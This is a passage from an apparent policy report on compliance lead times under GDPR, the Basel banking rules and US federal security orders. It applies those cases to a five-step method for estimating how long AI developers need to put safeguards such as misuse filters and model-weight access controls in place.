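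Two surveys taken at about the same time give a rough estimate of how long companies expected to need. ISACA's typical respondent, excluding those who didn't know, had started preparing six months to a year earlier. Capgemini's typical executive thought complete readiness was another six to nine months away. If both describe an ordinary company, it expected the whole job to take 12 to 21 months. Google spent 18 months preparing, according to Computer Weekly. A company that expected to need 21 months could have finished before May 2018 if it had started when Parliament approved the law.

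This estimate combines two different samples, and it could miss some earlier starts because of the gap in ISACA's answers. It also relies on the companies' own forecasts, which turned out to be much too optimistic.

### After the deadline

Executives' forecasts to Capgemini in spring 2018 implied that about 97 percent of organisations would be completely ready for the GDPR by July 2019. Capgemini's *Championing Data Protection and Privacy Report* (2019), published that September, found that 28 percent reported being compliant and another 30 percent reported being close. The second survey covered a somewhat different mix of countries and industries, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The most common explanation executives gave, mentioned by 38 percent, was the difficulty of bringing old IT systems into line.

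Researchers who checked compliance directly found that organisations had done the visible work first. For *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019), Degeling, Utz and colleagues monitored 6,579 popular websites across the EU's 28 member states. By the deadline, 84.5 percent had a privacy policy, and 72.6 percent of sites with an existing policy had updated it at around that time. The share with a notice about cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a visitor, rose from 46 percent in January 2018 to 62 percent after the deadline, but progress then slowed noticeably.

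Many consent notices did not meet the law's conditions. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 British websites that used one of the five most popular consent tools. Only 11.8 percent met three minimum requirements: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and optional boxes had to start unticked.

Access requests test whether a company can find its data. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, sent requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. The vendors fulfilled between 15 and 53 percent of the requests in each round, and did worse in the last round than when enforcement began. App vendors aren't typical of all organisations, but the decline suggests that a control can get worse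 after its deadline if staff run it by hand and the organisation stops paying attention to it.

Companies' own answers about access requests were no better. Deloitte's *Just 30% of organisations respond to customer data requests within GDPR timeframe* (2018) surveyed 1,100 organisations six months after the deadline. More than two-thirds said they typically answered requests late, yet 92 percent were confident that they could demonstrate compliance in the long term. The organisations gave a much less flattering answer about this specific task than about compliance in general.

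The longest record of the tail comes from Bitkom, the German digital industry association, which has repeatedly surveyed representative samples of companies with at least 20 employees by telephone. Some samples had about 500 companies. As a lobby group, Bitkom has a reason to stress the law's burden, but it asked much the same question each time. The series starts with Bitkom's *3 von 4 Unternehmen verfehlen die Frist der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2018), in which companies forecast how compliant they would be by the deadline. The later figures come from E-3 Magazine's *Hardly any progress in the implementation of the GDPR* (2019), Bitkom's *Zwei Drittel der Unternehmen haben DS-GVO größtenteils umgesetzt* (2019), Dehmel (2021), in *Datenschutz als Daueraufgabe für die Wirtschaft*, and Bitkom (2026).

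| German companies that had implemented the GDPR | Fully | Mostly | Fully or mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 (forecast for the deadline) | 24% | 32% | 56% |
| September 2018 | 24% | 40% | 64% |
| September 2019 | 25% | 42% | 67% |
| 2020 | 20% | 37% | 57% |
| 2021 | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| 2024 | | | 71% |

Between September 2018 and 2024, the combined share rose by only seven percentage points. In 2024, more than eight years after Parliament approved the rules, 28 percent of companies had still implemented them only partly or not at all.

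The "fully" column is a poor guide to lead time. In 2020 and 2021, companies could answer "fully" only if they had also set up a process for reviewing and improving their work. In a 2025 survey by Bitkom (2026), 86 percent of companies said implementation is never complete, and 82 percent were unsure exactly what the GDPR requires. The combined column is more useful, but it still reflects the companies' own judgement. The combined figure fell by ten points in 2020, too large a drop to attribute to chance in samples of this size. Companies may have been judging themselves more strictly by then, or facing new demands.

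### Companies that never aimed for full compliance

Some companies that fell short had not been trying to comply fully. Most of Deloitte's respondents planned a "defensible position" for May 2018, which meant dealing with the largest risks first and being able to justify what they had left undone. In a survey of privacy professionals by their association, the IAPP (2018), 19 percent of those at organisations that were not fully compliant said their organisation never would be. If a company stops at 80 percent because it judges the rest not worth the money, the unfinished 20 percent is not evidence of how long the work takes. The long tail in the surveys therefore overstates the lead time, by an amount we can't work out from the answers.

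But lack of time also limited the choice. Deloitte's respondents ranked it first among their reasons for not expecting full compliance, ahead of the ambiguous text and the difficulty of some requirements. A company that starts a year late may settle for a defensible position because it can no longer reach anything better, and in a survey it looks the same as a company that deliberately aimed no higher.

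The objection is also weaker for duties with a clear test. A company may reasonably put off mapping a minor database, but it still has to answer a customer within a month, and most of the organisations in Deloitte's later survey did not. Only a fifth of them had aimed for the bare minimum in May, so low ambition can't account for all the late answers. To meet their access and deletion duties, many organisations needed at least six months more than the 25 they had been given.

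A defensible position also makes more sense for privacy than for some AI safeguards. A customer gets most of the benefit if a company finds and deletes 90 percent of their data, but an AI developer that closes nine of the ten routes for copying its model weights can still have the whole model stolen through the tenth.

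## Basel: bank capital rules and risk-data systems

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees international standards for banks. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, it asked the largest banks to raise their capital ratio, which measures how large a loss a bank can absorb, and to build data systems that could add up the whole bank's risks quickly and accurately. Every bank in the Committee's sample reached the capital target about 18 months before the final deadline. Only two of 31 banks fully complied with the data requirements in 2022, six years after the deadline for those systems.

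The same rule-maker set both requirements, and many of the same banks had to meet them. The difference in speed therefore probably comes from the kind of work involved, or from how hard supervisors pushed banks to comply.

The Committee cannot impose either requirement itself, because its decisions have no legal force and it relies on its members to carry them out (Basel Committee, 2023). A capital standard binds a bank only once the bank's own country, or the EU, has adopted it. A Basel implementation date is a commitment among national authorities, so a bank can have much longer notice than that date suggests.

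### Capital: seven annual steps

The main capital ratio is

capital ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity is mostly the money shareholders have put in and the profits the bank has kept. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with risky ones counting for more than safe ones. In the Basel III agreement of 2010, the Committee raised the minimum ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets from 2 to 4.5 percent and added a buffer of 2.5 percent, for a target of 7 percent. The increase came in annual steps. A bank that dips into its buffer can keep operating but has to restrict dividends and bonuses.

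| From 1 January | Minimum | Buffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | | 3.5% |
| 2014 | 4.0% | | 4.0% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | | 4.5% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |

The central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Committee chose small steps so that banks could keep lending while they built up capital. A bank with €6 billion of common equity and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 6 percent. To reach 7 percent, it can add €1 billion of equity or cut its risk-weighted assets to about €86 billion. Adding the equity by keeping €250 million of profit a year would take four years. The bank could reach 7 percent much faster by selling new shares, if investors will buy them, or by refusing new loans as old ones are repaid. But if every bank stopped lending at once in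 a weak economy, companies would struggle to borrow. The length of the phase-in therefore reflects a wish to protect lending, and is little guide to how fast a bank could have raised its ratio.

Banks moved faster than the timetable required. The Basel Committee (2018) found that all the banks it monitored met the minimum and the target on 30 June 2017. According to Investment Executive, the Committee measured them on a "fully phased-in" basis, meaning against the full 4.5 and 7 percent. RegTech Analyst's *Basel Committee publishes monitoring results for Basel III* reports a sample of 193 banks, 106 of them large and internationally active.

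Many banks probably reached 7 percent years earlier. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) reports that the large euro-area banks it supervises directly already had a combined ratio of 11.1 percent at the end of 2013, the first year of the phase-in. A combined ratio can hide weak banks, though, and the rules on what counts as capital were still getting stricter.

The ratio doesn't show which route a bank took. The ECB attributes the latest rise, from 15.7 percent in 2024 to 16.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025, mostly to banks retaining strong profits. That is only weak evidence about the years before 2019, when some banks needed much larger increases and profits were often lower.

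Under a related requirement, the largest banks must have enough equity and special debt to cover the losses if they fail. Authorities can cancel this debt or turn it into shares, so it counts towards the requirement, and a bank that falls short can sell more of it to investors. At the end of 2016, the banks that fell short needed another €116 billion between them. Investment Executive reported that the shortfall was down to €68 billion by June 2018, three and a half years before the full requirement applied.

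### The final package and its postponements

A bank can also raise its ratio without raising money or giving up any business. Large banks may use their own models to set some risk weights, and if a model rates the same loans as safer, the ratio goes up. The Committee limited this in the last part of Basel III, agreed in December 2017. Once the rule is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. The Committee finalised the package's new rules for market risk, the risk of losses on traded investments, in January 2019.

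The first start date was 1 January 2022. More than four years later, the rules still do not apply everywhere.

| Authority | First start date | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 1 January 2022 | Its governing group moved the date to 1 January 2023 because of the pandemic |
| EU | 1 January 2025 | Most rules began on that date; the European Commission moved the market-risk rules to January 2026, then January 2027 |
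| UK | 1 January 2025 | The Bank of England moved the date to July 2025, then January 2026, then January 2027 |
| US | 1 July 2025 | Regulators replaced their 2023 proposal in March 2026 and had no final rule by 1 December 2026 |

In 2023, after its revised implementation date had passed, the Basel Committee reported that only around a third of its member jurisdictions had put all or most of the package in place.

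A lack of capital doesn't explain these delays well. On June 2018 data, banks needed another €30.1 billion to meet the final package, less than half of the gap in loss-absorbing debt and equity at the time. The authorities were largely waiting for each other. The Bank of England said it delayed to 2027 because American plans were uncertain, and the Commission did not want to put European banks at a disadvantage in trading. This reasoning resembles the competitor clauses in AI developers' frameworks, except that here the rule-makers made the argument on the banks' behalf. Meanwhile, according to Mondaq's *Regulatory monitoring*, EU banks that use their own market-risk models continue to calculate their market-risk capital requirement under the old rules.

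In the US, the content of the rules changed as well as the date. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that regulators' 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent for the banks it affected. A 2024 version would have raised them by 9 percent for the very largest banks. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) describes the three proposals that replaced the 2023 plan in March 2026. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress she expected to finish the rules soon but gave no date.

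An American bank that had started building systems for the 2023 proposal would have wasted some of that work. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) point out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the March proposals contain no deadline, and that without one, risk teams struggle to get the money and staff to begin. Where that happens, the lead time may not have started. The small American companies that kept getting extensions under Sarbanes-Oxley were in a similar position, although they had a date to plan for.

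### BCBS 239: adding up a bank's risks

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, many banks struggled to work out how much it owed them. In January 2013 the Basel Committee responded with its *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually known by their document number, BCBS 239. Eleven of the principles apply to banks:

- Principles 1 and 2 cover management's responsibility for risk data, and the computer systems that hold them.
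- Principles 3 to 6 require a bank to collect its risk data accurately, completely and quickly, and to answer unexpected questions.
- Principles 7 to 11 require accurate, clear and regular reports to the people who make decisions.

According to the Basel Committee's *Progress report on banks' implementation of the principles* (2017), banks that regulators named as globally systemically important in 2011 and 2012 had to comply by January 2016, which gave them three years.

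To see what the principles demand, suppose a large airline is about to fail and a bank's board wants to know by evening how much the bank could lose. The bank may have lent to the airline in London, leased it aircraft through an Irish subsidiary, sold it fuel-price contracts in New York and bought its bonds in Singapore. Each office may list the airline under a different customer code. The bank has to find all these positions, recognise that they belong to one customer, convert them to the same terms and check the total against its accounts. Good systems can do this largely automatically. Without them, staff will spend the day copying figures between spreadsheets.

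National supervisors rate each bank from 1 to 4 on each of the eleven principles. A 4 means the bank fully complies, a 3 means only minor work remains, a 2 means the bank needs to do significant work, and a 1 means it has not implemented the principle. A bank counts as fully compliant only if it scores 4 on all eleven.

The Basel Committee published three progress reports before the deadline and has published four since. The first count in the table comes from the trade publication A-Team Insight. The next two come from the Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020), and the last from Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023).

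| Published | Year assessed | Banks | Fully compliant | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 2016 | Those named in 2011–12 | 1 | Compliance "unsatisfactory" |
| June 2018 | 2017 | 30 | 3 | Delays, mainly because IT projects were complex and depended on each other |
| April 2020 | End of 2018 | 34 | 0 | Average ratings up on every principle; nine banks had significant work left on their IT |
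| November 2023 | 2022 | 31 | 2 | Six of the 11 principles stalled or went backwards |

The banks were too optimistic, as companies had been about the GDPR. In the 2020 report, 29 of the 34 banks expected full compliance by the end of 2021. Some may have meant only that they would be largely compliant, since the Committee described most banks as expecting to implement the principles "fully or in large part" by the end of 2020. The pandemic also interrupted their plans. But only two of 31 banks achieved full compliance, and neither explanation accounts for much of so large a shortfall.

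### Why the count fell to zero

Between the 2017 and 2018 assessments, the number of fully compliant banks fell from three to none, although the average rating rose for every principle. Part of the explanation, according to the Committee, is that banks understood the problem better and had examined their systems more thoroughly. They had also extended their projects to more of their data, and many had begun to include regulatory reports, financial accounts and plans for winding up the bank in a crisis. Some supervisors had raised their expectations as they gained experience. The larger sample can't explain the fall, because adding banks doesn't remove the ones that already comply.

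A bank can lose its rating for ordinary business reasons too. If it buys a competitor, it takes over a new set of customer codes and databases, and may no longer be able to add up its risks reliably. The Committee therefore expects banks to review their compliance after every merger or large change to the business.

By 2022 two banks fully complied, up from none, but Forvis Mazars' *Risk data aggregation risk reporting* (2024) notes that compliance with six principles had stalled or gone backwards. PwC's *BCBS 239 Progress Report* shows the average rating rising only from 3.14 in 2019 to 3.17 in 2022.

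An average just above 3 means that a typical bank had only minor work left on a typical principle. The count is much stricter, because a single 3 among ten 4s excludes a bank. The best measure for judging lead time probably lies between the two. A bank with mostly 3s may be able to answer the board's question about the airline on most days, but these systems are judged by whether they work in a crisis.

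Some supervisors test this directly with fire drills, in which they ask a bank for an unexpected figure and check how quickly and accurately it answers. The results would be better evidence than the ratings of when the systems began to work, but the Committee's reports don't include results for individual banks.

### A number and a system

The capital ratio was easier to fix because the finance department could change it without changing how the rest of the bank worked. Equity raised in London counts towards the whole group's ratio, and each extra €100 million improves that ratio even if the bank raises no more. A bank can also plan the last part of the increase with some confidence, because it knows what the earlier parts cost.

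A risk-data system is much less useful until most of its parts are in place. A bank first needs common definitions, so that "customer" and "default" mean the same thing in every office. It can then give each customer a single code, connect the local databases, and check the combined figures against the accounts. If one large subsidiary still uses the old codes, every group total may be wrong. An AI developer would have the same problem if it had to track every copy of its model weights across all its computers.

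The order of the work also makes it hard to speed up. The Committee warned that banks that struggle with Principles 1 and 2 will struggle with the other nine, because those depend on management and IT. In its 2020 report, the Committee blamed old systems that don't fit together, the complications of past mergers, and IT projects that have to wait for other IT projects. These reasons had hardly changed over the years. Doubling the staff may halve the time it takes to list a bank's databases, but the extra staff can't connect a database to a new platform that another team hasn't finished.

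Banks can work around faults in their risk data by having staff correct the data by hand each month, or by building a separate spreadsheet for the figures that supervisors ask about most. The ECB found many such workarounds, often with weak checks and no documentation (*Sound risk data reporting*, 2025). Staff had to keep making the same corrections because banks had not repaired the faults at their source. Some banks have since replaced their quick fixes with more thorough ones, and the Committee's report links this change to later completion dates. A bank's forecast completion date therefore moves back when it starts the work that could solve the problem.

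The two kinds of requirement also depend on each other. Of the five fines the ECB imposed in 2025, four concerned banks' models for credit risk and one concerned a bank's miscalculation of its risk-weighted assets. These errors affect the denominator of the capital ratio. A bank can report a ratio of 12 percent the day after it raises new equity, but that figure may be wrong if the data or models used to calculate it are flawed.

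### Unable, or under too little pressure?

Banks may have missed the data deadline because they couldn't meet it, or because they faced few consequences for missing it. For years supervisors relied mainly on persuasion. In 2017, after the deadline had passed, the Committee asked supervisors to provide "the necessary incentives" for full compliance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on progress in adopting the principles* (2017). In 2023 the Committee was still asking them to consider "more forceful measures."

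The ECB's record is similar. In 2019 it wrote to all the banks it directly supervises, urging substantial and timely improvements, but many of the weaknesses remained, according to Management Solutions' *Guide on RDARR*. In 2022 it began a three-year campaign of inspections at about a third of these banks, most of which are smaller than those in the Committee's counts. In May 2024 it published a guide to its minimum expectations. Such guides do not create legal obligations, according to PwC Legal's *ECB SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026).

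The inspectors' findings suggest that banks were slow partly because they gave the work low priority. At several banks, the management board paid too little attention to risk data. Some banks had left important subsidiaries or risks out of their projects, and some had no plans for an independent team to check the work. In separate reviews in 2024, the ECB found that many banks had not recently compared their systems with the principles, and that banks repeatedly failed to give credible completion dates. A bank can name the person responsible for its data and list what is missing without new computers, so not having done so eight years after the deadline suggests a lack of effort.

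The ECB's work on climate risk gives some idea of how banks respond to stronger pressure. In 2023 and 2024 it issued 37 binding decisions requiring banks to improve how they manage climate and environmental risks. In 31 of them it threatened a penalty for every day a bank was late. These penalties run for up to six months, according to Mondaq's *ECB climate related enforcement*. The ECB reports that banks complied before the deadline in the vast majority of cases. In 2025 it imposed a penalty of €187,650 on one bank that did not. None of the ECB's penalties that year was for weaknesses in risk data.

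But the climate decisions required easier work than the data projects did. The bank that paid penalties had failed to assess within four months which climate risks mattered to it. A team can do most of that assessment without touching the bank's main computer systems. Daily penalties might have got the data projects started sooner, but banks would still have had to connect hundreds of databases in the right order.

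The ratings also suggest that banks were slow partly because the work was hard. By the end of 2018, banks had made substantial progress in assigning responsibility for data, but nine of 34 still had significant work to do on IT. If they had ignored the principles, we would expect them to do badly on both. Banks also had their own reasons to finish, since better data reduce their costs and help them spot losses early. Progress has been slow even under closer supervision. The ECB said three years of extra attention had produced "gradual progress", and still judged progress in 2025 insufficient.

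Both explanations seem to be partly right. Weak pressure probably delayed the start and kept the projects small, and the structure of the work made them slow once under way. One bank complied fully in 2016, less than four years after the Committee published the principles, but it may have had simpler systems or started early, and it had lost its perfect score by the end of 2018. Nearly all the others needed more than nine years under the pressure that supervisors actually applied. We can't tell from this record how many years sooner banks would have complied if they had faced a real penalty.

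The ECB now has a process that requires banks to give dates and interim milestones for fixing their data systems, and it could impose daily penalties as a last step. The results could eventually show how fast banks can rebuild these systems when they face fines for delay.

However, counting the problems that supervisors have closed will not be enough, because the backlog may shrink faster than banks repair their systems. At the end of 2025, the ECB had around 12,000 unfinished demands for improvements of all kinds, an average of about 100 per bank, according to *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026). It has let banks close minor items without further checks, and it planned to begin a review in October 2026 that would allow supervisors to stop following up the less important ones.

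## How to estimate the lead time of a new control

Lead times under Sarbanes-Oxley, the GDPR and the Basel rules ranged from about a year and a half to more than nine years. A developer planning a safeguard needs a narrower estimate, which it can get in five steps: classifying the control, finding past cases of the same kind, correcting their lead times for known distortions, adjusting for its own circumstances, and stating the result as a range.

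### Step 1: classify the control

Most controls belong to one of four classes:

- **Switch-off or access limit.** Staff remove something or stop people using it. A developer might withdraw a risky feature, or shorten the list of employees who may copy the model weights.
- **Policy with trained staff.** People follow a new procedure, such as reporting a data breach within 72 hours.
- **Technical measure inside one system.** Engineers add or repair something in one place, such as a filter on a model's answers.
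- **Rebuild across the organisation.** Many systems have to change and work together, as in the banks' risk-data projects.

Some of the best evidence that a control's class matters comes from US federal agencies, because the same agencies had to do several kinds of security work for one department. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) reviewed five orders that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had issued to civilian agencies.

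| Order | Kind of work | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company (September 2017) | Switch-off | 90 days to begin removal | Complete by April 2018 |
| Repair critical flaws in internet-facing systems (May 2015) | Technical measure, usually with a known fix | 30 days per flaw | Median of 16 days in the first year, 6 in the second |
| Protect network devices from known hacking tools (September 2016) | Technical measure; for many agencies, a rebuild | 45 days | About half the devices after six months, all by October 2018 |
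| Strengthen email and web security (October 2017) | Technical measures on every internet domain | 90 days to a year | 6 of 83 agencies met every requirement after a year |
| Repair weaknesses in the most important systems (May 2018) | Often a redesign of the network | 30 days per weakness | 160 of 196 weaknesses missed the deadline |

The order on network devices was urgent because DHS knew of hacking tools aimed at those devices. Yet the agencies finished almost two years late, because many devices were too old to repair and others supported critical operations. Urgency didn't speed up the work much once the agencies had to replace equipment throughout their networks.

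If a control belongs to more than one class, it is better to split it up and estimate each part separately. For example, a misuse filter may also need trained staff to review what it flags. If two teams can build the filter and train the reviewers at the same time, the lead time is that of the slower job. If training can't start until the filter is finished, the lead time is the sum of the two.

### Step 2: find comparable cases

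In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people forecast badly when they think only about the project in front of them and ignore how similar projects turned out. The resulting optimism is known as the planning fallacy.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells an example from Kahneman's own work. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, whose members estimated they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, an expert in curriculum development, tried to recall how comparable teams had done. About 40 percent had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

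Reference class forecasting is a way to avoid this mistake. The planner records how long similar past projects took, then estimates where the new project probably falls in that spread. The British government has used the method to set the allowances for optimism that planners must add to their estimates for transport projects, according to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018).

The team's own estimate can still be useful. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends moving it towards the average of the past cases:

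corrected estimate = class average + r × (team's estimate − class average)

Here r is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well such estimates have predicted results. Suppose a team expects to need 6 months, similar projects took 16 months on average, and r is 0.4. The corrected estimate is 16 + 0.4 × (6 − 16) = 12 months. If the team has no record of accurate forecasts, r should be close to 0 and the corrected estimate close to 16 months.

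The past cases used for the estimate should involve the same kind of work, even if they come from another field. A filter for questions about biological weapons probably has more in common with a bank's fraud filter than with a law on laboratory safety. The cases should also include failed projects, because leaving them out makes such projects look faster and less risky than they were.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* warns that valid data are the hardest part to get. AI developers have published very few usable dates, so for now most of the cases have to come from outside AI.

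### Fast cases

A list drawn only from financial and privacy rules would make controls look slow to put in place, because nobody treated those rules as an emergency. Organisations moved much faster in three security cases.

**Cockpit doors.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US required airlines to fit cockpit doors that could stop an intruder. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the rule in January 2002 with a deadline of 9 April 2003. According to Flight International, the FAA reported on that date that 10,000 aircraft worldwide had the new doors, 5,800 of them in the US. Boeing (2003) called this an 18-month effort, which began in October 2001 when airlines, pilots, manufacturers and the FAA met to develop standards.

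An international working group had been developing security standards for aircraft design, including cockpit protection, since 1999, according to the FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002). If we count from then, the lead time was about four years. Congress also told the FAA to skip the usual public comment before adopting the rule. The goal was easy to test because a door had to withstand an impact of 300 joules, a pull of 250 pounds, and handgun fire.

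The FAA also allowed a temporary measure. From October 2001 it let airlines fit simple internal locks without the usual prior approval, and most had done so by January 2002, when the FAA made the locks compulsory. It refused to extend the final deadline for American Airlines and AirTran, as Aviation Week's *No Dice* reported.

The FAA achieved this speed partly by postponing some of the work. In 2002 the aviation journalist Karen Walker reported that much of the certification was unfinished, because it was hard to design a door that kept intruders out and still met the safety standards for a sudden loss of cabin pressure. Some doors were still uncertified at the deadline, and the FAA's *Flightcrew Compartment Access and Door Designs* (2003) gave airlines until 31 July to complete certification if the doors were already installed and strong enough. The FAA also postponed rules for the walls,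 floors and ceilings around the cockpit. Congress stopped it from enforcing the deadline on cargo aircraft, and the FAA's *Flightdeck Security on Large Cargo Airplanes* (2003) later let cargo operators use approved security procedures instead of new doors.

**Emergency cybersecurity orders.** On 25 September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies that attackers were exploiting two flaws in Cisco firewalls. CISA's *ED 25-03* gave agencies until the end of the next day to install Cisco's updates, until 30 September to disconnect devices that Cisco was about to stop supporting, and until 2 October to report a full inventory. In February 2026 CISA allowed about two days for updates to another Cisco product, according to MeriTalk. Such deadlines are realistic only because the manufacturer has already written the update.

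Even so, some of the work was done badly. Almost seven weeks after the September deadline, CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) warned that several organisations wrongly believed they had installed the necessary updates. The Record reported that agencies had listed devices as "patched" when they were still running vulnerable software. In April 2026, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told providers to fix the same two flaws if they had not already, and to check for signs that attackers had got in.

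**Removing Kaspersky software.** In September 2017 DHS ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's products because it feared the Russian government could exploit them. Agencies had 30 days to look for the software, 60 to write a plan and 90 to begin removing it. By April 2018, about seven months after the order, all of them had removed it or confirmed they didn't have it. Of the 12 agencies GAO examined closely, ten found none, and the slower of the other two finished removing it in 12 weeks. The order did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, and DHS relied on the agencies' own reports that the work was done.

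In each case, somebody had already done much of the difficult thinking, or there was little to design, so the cases are a good guide to how fast organisations can install a known solution, but not to how long they need to invent one. The table therefore separates technical measures that use a known solution from those that engineers still have to design.

| Class of control | Comparable cases | Starting range |
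|---|---|---|
| Switch-off or access limit | Kaspersky removal; temporary cockpit locks | Days to 7 months |
| Policy with trained staff | Banks' climate-risk assessments; large companies' financial controls | 4 to 19 months |
| Technical measure, known fix | Federal agencies' repairs of critical flaws | Days to 2 months |
| Technical measure, not yet designed | Anthropic's automated jailbreak finder; cockpit doors | 7 to 18 months |
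| Rebuild across the organisation | Federal network devices; GDPR access and deletion; banks' risk data | 2 to more than 9 years |

Each of these ranges is based on a handful of cases, so they are only starting points. Most of the cases also predate AI that can write much of a company's software. Faster coding should shorten the time spent building a control, but it probably has less effect on the time spent waiting for suppliers, agreeing on definitions or testing the control against attackers.

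### Step 3: correct for distortions

Recorded lead times can be too long or too short, and the errors won't necessarily cancel out, so it is safer to correct each case before combining them.

Notice periods are the least reliable figures because they partly reflect politics. Congress excused small American companies from an audit of their controls after years of complaints, and regulators phased in the Basel capital rules slowly to protect lending. Where possible, planners should measure how long the work itself takes.

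Work also tends to expand to fill the time available. Many companies left their GDPR preparations until the last year, so counting from the law's approval overstates their lead time. Federal agencies had no deadline for repairing critical flaws until 2015, when DHS set a 30-day limit, which it partly credited for faster repairs.

Surveys and progress reports, by contrast, usually understate lead times, because people report a control as finished when they have installed it, or when they believe they have, as with the Cisco updates. DHS used its own scans to check compliance with only two of the five orders in GAO's review, and relied on what agencies told it for the other three.

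An audit is better evidence, but a control can pass one and still not work. Most of the American companies that had to correct their accounts had earlier received a clean opinion on their controls. A control can also stop working after it passes. Between October 2018 and May 2019, three federal agencies fell out of compliance with the email and web requirements, while three more began meeting all of them. The best end date for the lead time is therefore the date the control first passed a realistic test, provided there is evidence that it kept working afterwards.

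The planner also has to decide what counts as finished. By May 2019 agencies had met each email and web requirement on 83 to 99 percent of their domains, but only 7 percent of agencies had met every requirement on every domain. For a safeguard against theft, full coverage is usually the right standard.

### Step 4: adjust for the organisation

Adjustments are risky because a planner can use them to bring the original optimism back. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) advises making them only on strong evidence that the new project is better or worse than past ones. A team's confidence in its own skill isn't strong evidence, because nobody has tested that skill on this project yet.

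**Size.** The number of systems that have to change is a better guide to lead time than the number of employees. One agency in GAO's sample had two email domains and ten web hosts, while another had 262 domains and 2,848 hosts. A large organisation can hire more engineers, but in a rebuild it also has to get more connections between systems right.

**Outside suppliers.** An organisation can't finish before its suppliers do. DHS told agencies to disable a weak form of email encryption by February 2018, but more than 50 of them used email suppliers that did not let them disable it. Seven of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample still had this problem in April 2019, 14 months after the deadline. The planner should ask each supplier for a date and check how reliably that supplier has met earlier dates.

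**Penalties.** A credible penalty makes managers start sooner and give the work more staff. Airlines had a strong reason to meet the cockpit-door deadline because aircraft without the doors could not serve US airports. But a penalty doesn't help when the work is waiting for a part that the supplier can't yet deliver.

**Unclear standards.** If nobody has decided what a control must achieve, some of the work has to wait. For example, the EU AI Act's rules for most high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies that follow certain official technical standards can presume that they comply. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations to write these standards by April 2025. They missed this deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025,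 last updated in October 2026). The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of standards or other support. PPC Land reported that the rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that this support was ready, while negotiators in Parliament wanted a fixed date. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. It gives the late arrival of standards and national authorities as reasons why compliance had been harder than expected.

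The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request. The plan had allowed 23 months for the whole set. The Commission had not yet asked for standards for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build.

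The 16 months are another notice period, so we can't use them to estimate how long companies need. A late standard also delays only part of the work. Suppose a company has 12 months of groundwork that any standard would require, such as listing its AI systems, and six months of work that depends on the standard's details. If the standard arrives in month 20, the company can finish in month 26 if it has already done the groundwork, but not until month 38 if it waited for the standard before starting.

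### Step 5: state a range

A single date doesn't show how uncertain an estimate is. In the first year of the 30-day limit, federal agencies took a median of 16 days to repair a critical flaw but an average of 53, because a few repairs took much longer. A planner who promised 16 days would have been late about half the time, sometimes by months.

A range based on past projects also allows for problems that nobody has thought of, which a team will miss if it only adds up a list of known risks. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric project, points out that past outcomes include the effects of risks that planners had not identified.

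With only two or three past cases, the ends of the range do not correspond to precise probabilities. The planner should name the case behind each end so that others can challenge the choice. The planner should also estimate separately the chance that the project never succeeds, because a range in months does not include it.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer wants two safeguards: a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and an access system that records and limits every copy of its model weights. The example is invented, but the comparable cases are real.

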